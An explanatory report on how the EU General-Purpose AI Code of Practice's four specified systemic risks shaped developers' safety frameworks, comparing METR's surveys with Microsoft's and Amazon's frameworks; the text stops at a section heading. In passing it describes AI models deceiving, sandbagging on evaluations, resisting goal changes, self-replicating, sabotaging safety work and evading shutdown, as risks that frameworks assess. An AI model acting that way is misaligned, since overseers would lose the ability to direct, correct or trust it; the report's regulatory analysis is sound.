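# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice's list of systemic risks has affected AI developers' safety frameworks

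## The Code, its signatories and developers' safety frameworks

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code's safety and security chapter names four severe risks that every company following the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

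Many large developers already had safety frameworks, documents that set out which severe risks they would watch for. Nearly all of these frameworks dealt with weapons of mass destruction, but very few mentioned manipulation. If the Code affected developers' choices, the risks they listed after July 2025 should differ from those they listed before.

### What the AI Act asks of providers

The Act calls a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations. These operations are single arithmetic steps, and their total roughly measures the size of a training run. Article 53 gives all providers of such models duties on transparency and copyright, and Article 55 adds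 safety duties for providers of models "with systemic risk".

The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through products that other companies build on a model. Many dangers could fit this definition, which doesn't name any specific ones.

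Article 51 sets the criteria for this class. The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the text as consolidated at 27 July 2026. Under that text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

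In practice, whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk depends heavily on the computing power used to train it. The article presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. A provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can adjust the threshold as the technology changes. By July 2025 the class included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025).

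Article 55(1) then gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- to evaluate the model in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- to assess and mitigate those risks;
- to track and report serious incidents;
- to keep the model secure, both physically and against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers, can enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models that were already on the market.

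The Act itself is much less clear about what the duties mean in practice. CSET calls the law "relatively vague" on this point because it requires a provider to assess "possible systemic risks" without saying how. A developer relying only on the Act could reasonably have argued for several different lists of risks.

### What the Code is

The Code is meant to supply that missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code is based on Article 56 of the Act but is not legally binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes it as a bridge until European technical standards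 are ready.

It has three chapters, which separate groups of authors drafted:

- **Transparency** contains a standard form on which a provider documents its model.
- **Copyright** covers the policy that a provider must have for complying with EU copyright law.
- **Safety and Security** sets out how to manage systemic risks.

The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which applies only to the few companies with models classed as posing systemic risk. This chapter is the longest of the three and the only one that deals with safety frameworks. It requires signatories to have a framework and to write a Model Report for each model explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

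A company that signs the Code can more easily show that it obeys the law. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) is worded more carefully. It says providers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance", and that the Commission will focus on checking whether they adhere to it. The FAQ also says that if a signatory has not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will assume good faith and not necessarily treat that as a breach. So a signatory whose framework still omitted one of the four risks in autumn 2025 was not clearly in breach, and slow changes to a company's documents are weak evidence that it ignored the Code.

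The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and signatories would be invited to sign any new version.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer. According to a note beneath the list, xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

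On 1 August 2025, Kroet reported 26 signatories in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, and the European Commission's page from that week also has 26 names, with xAI again listed separately. A later copy of the Commission's list has 28 names, which matches the February 2026 newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, whose total of 29 includes xAI. By 1 August 2026, the Commission had cut the list to the present 21.

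Between August 2025 and September 2026, eight names disappeared from the list of signatories: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing. Three were added: AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on its page. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the list shrank in the months before enforcement began, so some of these firms may have decided they had nothing to gain from staying, though this is speculation. The departures matter little for safety frameworks because every large developer that signed in 2025 is still on the list.

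The safety chapter also affects fewer companies than the total of 21, because its commitments are relevant only to providers with a model in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission treats adherence by other providers as optional, so a small company without such a model can sign the whole Code without having to take a position on loss of control.

### Providers that have not signed

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the best-known absentee. It announced before the first list appeared that it would not sign, and Kroet quotes its complaint that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI". (Meta did later sign a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, as the European Commission reports.)

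A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means". The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider operates. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it can rely on the Code for safety but must show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

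The suggested gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that have not signed it. A company that carries one out has to compare its own list of risks with the Code's four and explain any omissions. CSET similarly calls the Code a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators may expect from everyone. This influence is weaker than a commitment, though, because the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example of what a provider might do.

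### Safety frameworks before the Code

A safety framework is a developer's statement of which severe risks it assesses, what level of capability will lead it to act, and what it will then do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed it. The first framework followed that September.

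The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such protocols under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. By March 2025, METR could compare the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Code therefore turned an existing practice into a formal commitment.

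Most of the twelve frameworks worked in roughly the same way. The developer described how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and used that to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. It then tested its models against the threshold. If a model reached it, stronger safeguards had to be in place before the developer went further.

In Anthropic's framework of the time, for example, one threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. To judge this, the company compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year to work.

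METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting a model's deployment in eight, and conditions for halting its development in seven. Including a risk in a framework also did not guarantee serious testing. CSET cites an assessment in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

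METR's table of the risks in each framework predates the Code by four months, which makes it a good baseline. The comparison with the Code's four risks is below.

| Risk in the Code | Coverage in the twelve frameworks, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Eleven. Seven named all four kinds of weapon or "CBRN" as a whole; Magic, Naver, Meta and G42 named only biological or chemical ones. Cohere had no entry. |
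| Cyber offence | Nine. Anthropic and Naver had no entry; Cohere listed malware. |
| Loss of control | Two by name (Naver and xAI). Six others listed related capabilities, such as autonomous replication or automated AI research. Cohere, G42, Meta and Nvidia had neither. |
| Harmful manipulation | Two (OpenAI, as "persuasion", and Nvidia, as "persuasion and manipulation"). |

The loss-of-control row depends on whether automated AI research and development is judged to count. This means a model that can speed up the development of other models at the level of a human expert. It was one of the three most common concerns METR found, along with biological weapons and cyberattack, but the Code doesn't list it separately among its four risks. A model that does research well might contribute to a loss of control, but a company can test for research ability without testing whether people could still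 shut the model down. Anthropic and Amazon listed automated research and nothing closer to loss of control. Google DeepMind also listed deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. That is much closer to the Code's description of loss of control.

No such judgement is needed for manipulation, which ten of the twelve frameworks left out. The other two were Nvidia's and OpenAI's. Counting Nvidia's is generous, because it presented persuasion as one of several "potential" risks and METR did not find capability thresholds in it. OpenAI's framework graded each of its risk categories on a scale from low to critical, so OpenAI was the only one of the twelve companies with both an entry for manipulation and a set of levels to measure it against.

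The Commission now lists six of the twelve companies as full signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The other five, G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia, have not signed, so they offer a rough comparison, although they differ from the signatories in many other ways. METR's baseline does not include Mistral AI, the most prominent European signatory.

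METR repeated the exercise in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The number of frameworks covering manipulation stayed at two, as Google DeepMind had added "harmful manipulation", the Code's phrase, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list. The entry for Anthropic now included cyber operations. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta listed the same risks as in March.

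## What naming four risks requires of a signatory

Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Code, but in December 2025 METR found no entry for manipulation in either company's framework. Whether that fell short of their commitments depends on the wording of the Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the chapter into ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and lists the four risks in an appendix. Several measures refer to that appendix, and those references determine what a signatory has to write in its framework.

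### How the chapter defines the four risks

Appendix 1.4 defines the four "specified systemic risks" as follows:

- **CBRN:** the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making such weapons or materials much easier for malicious actors to develop, obtain or use, or greatly increasing the harm they could do with them.
- **Loss of control:** the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a conflict between the model's behaviour and human intentions or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking, resistance to changes in its goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems.
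- **Cyber offence:** the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. It might do so by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing the code that exploits them, or allowing attackers to hit many more targets.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the risk that a model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition draws particular attention to long exchanges and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

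Some of these definitions are wider than the entries in earlier frameworks. The CBRN definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and it names all four kinds of weapon, while some of those frameworks named fewer. The definition of harmful manipulation is narrower than the everyday meaning of the phrase. It concerns whole populations and people who make important decisions, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that flatters one user into buying a subscription.

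### An open search and a fixed list

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to search for any systemic risks that its own model might pose, and to add the four specified risks regardless of the results.

The search starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The signatory uses these to compile a list of candidate risks. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

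The signatory then decides which candidate risks are systemic. Appendix 1.2 repeats the tests in the Act's definition of systemic risk and adds six characteristics that count towards a risk being systemic. These include harm that outpaces safeguards, harm that is hard to reverse, and harm that a small number of people can trigger.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of these risks: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) and 13 other factors, such as a model's access to tools or its number of users. Automated AI research is one of the capabilities, so the Code treats it as a possible source of systemic risk. A company that treats it as a risk in its own right classifies it differently from the Code.

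The search leaves a lot to a company's judgement. A developer could put concentration of power on its candidate list, then conclude that its model doesn't pose that risk at a systemic level. It can't drop any of the four specified risks this way. It may decide that the danger of manipulation from its model is low enough to accept, but only after a full assessment. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, described the four in a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice* as risks that companies have to manage "by default".

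### Why a named risk needs a threshold

The practical difference between a named risk and any other is in Measure 4.1, which covers how a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable. The usual method is to define "systemic risk tiers", levels of capability that correspond to levels of risk. These tiers serve much the same purpose as the capability thresholds in earlier frameworks.

If tiers don't suit a risk that a signatory found in its own search, the measure lets the signatory define other appropriate criteria. For instance, a company worried about its model's effect on public mental health might set a maximum rate of harmful replies in test conversations, rather than specify a capability that would make the model dangerous.

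The exception does not cover the four specified risks. Each of these must have measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For manipulation, a signatory has to describe a level of capability that it could test for, so a general promise to monitor the risk does not satisfy the measure.

Requiring a tier that the company's models have not reached also keeps the framework from going out of date. When a model reaches the highest tier for cyber offence, the company has to define a higher one. For each tier, Measure 1.1 requires a general description of the safeguards the company would need. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

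All of this belongs in the safety framework. The chapter's glossary defines tiers as levels set out in the framework, and Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to describe and justify them there. A framework that has tiers for only two of the four risks is therefore incomplete under the Code, even if the signatory tests for the other two elsewhere.

The chapter can make a company set a tier for manipulation, but it doesn't say how high any tier should be. A company could choose a level that no model is likely to reach for years. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office and include a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, but the text gives no number that would settle a disagreement.

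### The work that each risk brings

Once a risk is on the list, a signatory has to take it through the same process as every other risk. Under Measure 2.2, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur. It then gathers background evidence, for example from research literature, incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model. It uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

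Appendix 3 sets demanding standards for the tests. Results must be reproducible and help predict how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its real level. They need relevant expertise and enough time, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, unless the company searched early for qualified ones and found none.

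After release, the signatory must also monitor how people use the model and give outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatories' joint taskforce discussed this part of the chapter with the AI Office on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office explained how information on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment.

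These rules apply to each risk separately, so each addition to the list requires more staff time, computing power and outside testing. This gives a company a practical reason to delay adding a risk it considers remote.

Appendix 2 lets a company skip outside tests for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different scenario for that risk. The older model can qualify as a reference if it was on the market before the Code came out, and the company knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A signatory might therefore release a small model in 2026 without outside tests for manipulation, by comparing it with a 2025 model that never had such tests either. The exemption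 is of little use for a company's most advanced models, which are likely to outscore all earlier models.

The chapter also sets deadlines for keeping the documents current and passing them to the AI Office:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria, and at least two weeks before release |
| Send the framework, or an update, to the AI Office | Five business days after approval |
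| Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt either |
| Send the Model Report to the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Update the Model Report for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

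Each time a company updates its framework, it must write a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. A company that adds manipulation as a risk has to give the AI Office a reason. If the changelog is public, it is one of the few direct sources of evidence on whether the Code prompted the change.

The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. Campos compared it to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. The signatory has to justify the model's remaining risks and describe what would make that justification fail. It must also supply all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If a signatory named a risk in its framework but did no further work on it, the report would obviously lack this material for that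 risk.

The company must also assign responsibility for the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing systemic risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the process, and providing assurance that it works. The framework has to describe who holds each role.

### A worked example

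Suppose a company that signs the Code has a safety framework covering CBRN, cyberattack and automated AI research, with one threshold for each. The company is about to release its most capable model yet.

The company begins by comparing its list of risks with Appendix 1.4. The list already covers CBRN and cyber offence, though the company should check that the CBRN entry includes accidents as well as radiological and nuclear weapons. The list has no entry for harmful manipulation. Its entry for automated AI research overlaps with loss of control, because the Code lists the autonomous creation or improvement of AI as one possible cause.

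If the company only renamed that entry "loss of control" and left the threshold as it is, the AI Office would have good grounds to ask for more. The literal wording of Measure 4.1 gives some support for only renaming the entry, since it requires at least one unreached tier per risk. But the tier must also be appropriate, which according to the glossary means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A test of research skill alone does not meet that standard for loss of control. The safer course is to keep the research threshold and add one for the ability to evade human oversight.

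Manipulation needs a new entry. The company could write one scenario in which a political group uses the model to hold personalised conversations with millions of voters, and another in which the model gradually misleads a minister's advisers. It would then need to define a measurable tier. A model might reach that tier if, over several rounds of conversation, it changes people's views on a policy question more than trained human campaigners do, by a stated margin. If earlier tests suggest that the new model can already do this, the company must also define a higher tier.

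After drafting the two entries, the company runs its own tests and looks for outside evaluators. It then compares the results with the tiers, allows for a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if they are. Otherwise it must strengthen its safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the model again.

The company must also carry out the open search for risks beyond the four, which might identify a fifth. It then approves the new framework, records the additions in the changelog and sends the full text to the AI Office within five business days. It sends the Model Report by the time it releases the model.

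This company's framework would cover at least four risks. Two of them would be new, and the company would have no earlier threshold to build on for one of those two. By METR's count, several signatories were in roughly this position in 2025.

### METR's example of a framework built on the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template for companies that want to write such a framework. The August 2025 version is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. It commits the company to always selecting the four specified risks for analysis and to adding others based on characteristics such as scale and speed.

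For three of the four, METR wrote sample tiers:

- **Cyber offence:** with 50% reliability, the model can solve offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.
- **CBRN:** the model can give non-experts guidance that significantly increases their chances of developing, acquiring or deploying a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people.
- **Loss of control:** there are two tiers. The model reaches one if it can complete, with 50% reliability, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. It reaches the other if it could sabotage safety-critical work inside the company, for instance by undermining security or corrupting its successors.

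METR therefore placed automated AI research under loss of control, as the company in the example might, but didn't consider it enough to cover that risk. It added the sabotage tier because a model's capacity for sabotage may differ from its ability to automate research. METR left radiological weapons out of the CBRN tier because it judged that they would cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because it judged that a model can't remove the difficulty of obtaining the material. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept those omissions, and METR warned that its example might not fully comply with the Code.

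METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank in its template. It inserted a note that a developer should define a measurable tier, followed by the Code's definition of harmful manipulation. The template suggests safeguards, such as a usage policy against manipulative applications and monitoring of conversations. It lists two pieces of persuasion research as possible tests, compared with ten suggestions for loss of control. It has sample scenarios for cyber offence, CBRN, automated research and deceptive alignment, but none for manipulation.

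The blank is some evidence that companies had little to copy when they addressed this risk in 2025. It may also reflect METR's expertise, which is more in autonomous capabilities than in persuasion. The task was possible, since OpenAI had graded persuasion on a scale before the Code existed.

In the version of 18 November 2025, METR marked which passages came from the Code and which from SB 53, a Californian law on the transparency of advanced AI. The four risks were still "always selected". METR said the document did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements", so the inclusion of a risk shows what METR thought the rules required, not necessarily what it would otherwise have advised.

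### What the public can see

Nearly all of these duties concern documents that go to the AI Office. Under Measure 1.4, the Office receives the unredacted framework. It also receives the full Model Report, except for anything national security law requires the company to remove.

Signatories have to disclose much less to the public. Under Measure 10.2, they have to publish only a summary of each document, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company whose models all count as "similarly safe or safer" doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework.

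A risk missing from a company's published framework may therefore be present in its confidential one. The same is true of thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether the thresholds missing from Microsoft's public document are also missing from the version it gave the AI Office. A company could also publish a general framework and write a separate document for the EU.

This defence is limited because the permitted removals cover sensitive details, and it's hard to see how naming "harmful manipulation" would endanger a safeguard or a trade secret. If a company omits one of the four risks from what it presents as the summary of its framework under the Code, the omission suggests a gap in the framework. The same omission is weaker evidence of a gap in a general policy that doesn't mention the Code. A published entry for manipulation is good evidence that the company accepts that the risk is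 its concern, but it doesn't show that the company has tested for it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, as Samwald and colleagues state at the start of the chapter. A signatory that leaves out manipulation doesn't automatically break the law, but it can no longer rely on the Code for that part of its duties and would have to persuade the AI Office by other means that it had assessed its systemic risks as Article 55 requires.

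The AI Office could do little about such a gap in the first year. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the 12 months from August 2025 as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. Older models have until 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a model's release date therefore matters as well as its developer. But a framework applies to a company's models in general, so a single new model is enough to require one.

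The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not delay enforcement against model providers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market.

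The AI Office first used its powers later that month, when it sent providers formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) date the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

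The Commission sent two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, one dealt with safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other dealt with transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. (Arab48 connects the figure of 30 with the safety questions, but Mondaq's account is more detailed.) The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that leading developers were among them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

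A request for information is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. But a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If that is right, non-signatories would benefit from having ready the gap analysis that the Commission suggests to them.

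The Commission has continued its inquiries since then, reviewing the companies' replies in October and questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn that a company's practice differs from its framework. Its reported inquiries so far have covered security, outside testing, monitoring, incidents and copyright. None of these is specific to manipulation, the risk that most frameworks lacked, although a company that had never tested for manipulation would find the questions on outside testing awkward to answer.

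## Microsoft and Amazon: the lists of two full signatories

Microsoft and Amazon have both signed all three chapters of the Code, so they have made the same commitments. Their lists of risks were very similar in February 2025, when each company published a safety framework. Both lists covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can do advanced work, such as AI research, on its own. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Amazon's published list doesn't seem to have changed.

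### The companies' reasons for signing

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on 18 July 2025 that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. According to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), he said the goal was to find "a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) confirms that the company had signed by 31 July. Smith's remarks concerned Microsoft's relations with the regulator and did not indicate his view of the four risks.

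A search found no comparable statement from Amazon. The closest is a complaint from CCIA Europe, a trade body that represents companies including Amazon, Google and Meta. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reports that CCIA Europe criticised the Code's demands as disproportionate within a day of the Code's publication. This is poor evidence of Amazon's own view, since Amazon and Google later signed the Code and Meta refused.

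The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in another way. Those benefits may have been enough to persuade Microsoft and Amazon to sign, even if they did not agree that manipulation belongs in a safety framework.

### Microsoft's framework before and after the Code

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked three capabilities:

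- **CBRN weapons:** significantly helping someone who wants to develop and deploy such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyberoperations:** significantly helping someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks.
- **Advanced autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks without people, including AI research and development.

Microsoft left other dangers to its general AI governance programme, especially those that depend on culture, local law or how a customer uses a model. It promised to revisit the list frequently and to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months. The changelog has no entry between February 2025 and February 2026, so if Microsoft held such a discussion in summer 2025, when it signed the Code, it did not lead to a new version.

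The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps those three capabilities and adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The Code's definition uses the same three verbs in the same order. The framework describes harmful manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", where the Code refers to the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour.

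Microsoft's list does not fully match the Code's. The Code's definition of manipulation also covers attempts to influence a few high-stakes decision-makers, which Microsoft's phrase "at scale" seems to leave out. Microsoft's CBRN entry still concerns only people who want a weapon, while the Code also covers accidents.

In its changelog, Microsoft calls the new version a "one year update following finalization" of the Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The first change it lists is the addition of the two risks. It doesn't match each change to a particular law, and California's act also covers models that escape their developer's control, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* explains. The changelog therefore shows that Microsoft was responding to regulation, including the Code,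 but not how much the Code contributed.

The update changed more than the list:

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tracked | Three | Five |
| Models screened | Those that Microsoft was developing for, or expected to have, frontier capabilities, and any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those covered by frontier-model rules in laws such as the EU, Californian and New York acts, and models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned |
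| In-depth assessment repeated | At least every six months | When a released model's risk profile changes materially |
| Framework reviewed | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

Microsoft's new screening rule probably brings more models under its framework, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. An existing model that Microsoft has fine-tuned, or trained further, is covered if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

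The other two changes loosened earlier promises. Microsoft says it changed the timing of its framework reviews to match its regulatory obligations, and the Code asks for such a review every 12 months. It attributes the change in repeated assessments to industry standards. So the same update that lengthened the list of risks also let Microsoft check some things less often. (The quick screening of models still happens at least every six months.)

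Microsoft also added a passage on how it looks for new risks. Its methods include expert interviews, literature reviews, incident monitoring and open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These methods resemble the open search that the Code requires in addition to assessing the four named risks.

Microsoft's 2025 framework mentioned automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, where signs of deception might appear. The 2026 version doesn't mention this safeguard, which is relevant to loss of control. Both versions describe their safeguards as examples, so Microsoft may still use it.

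### The missing risk levels

Microsoft rates a model as low, medium, high or critical for each capability, and an appendix describes each level. For cyberattack, a model is medium if it partly automates simple tasks for an unskilled attacker, such as choosing phishing targets. It is high if it gives people with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding new vulnerabilities and chaining them together. It is critical if it helps unskilled people exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts develop new and effective ways to attack hardened targets.

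The levels for advanced autonomy are the easiest to measure, because most of them depend on how long a task would take a person. A model at the low level can do basic tasks that take less than an hour, and one at the medium level can do a few hours' work but needs help with complicated errors. A model at the high level can do several days' worth of general work, or most coding tasks at an expert standard. One at the critical level could automate the whole AI research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

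The appendix has no levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. In two short, almost identical passages on these risks, Microsoft says it is researching how to evaluate models for them before release and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria". In the passage on manipulation, Microsoft adds that the danger often comes from particular uses of a model, and that it forbids customers to use its AI services to intentionally misinform or manipulate people.

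This leaves a gap in Microsoft's own procedure. Suppose the company is preparing a model that is unusually persuasive. The initial screening uses benchmarks for six general abilities:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- reasoning over long texts;
- spatial understanding;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

None of these directly measures persuasion, so strong persuasive ability alone would not prompt closer evaluation. Microsoft says general benchmarks are currently the most useful early warning, and that it intends to test for all five tracked capabilities more directly as methods improve.

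If the model does well enough on the general benchmarks, Microsoft assesses it in depth. Its testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. For cyberattack, they can then compare the results with the four descriptions and choose a rating. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards until the rating falls to low or medium, or pause the work.

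The testers have no descriptions to compare the manipulation results with, but the executives who approve a release must still receive a case that the model's risk is low or medium. The executives could make a reasonable judgement about manipulation, but the framework doesn't tell them what would count as too much.

### Whether Microsoft has met Measure 4.1

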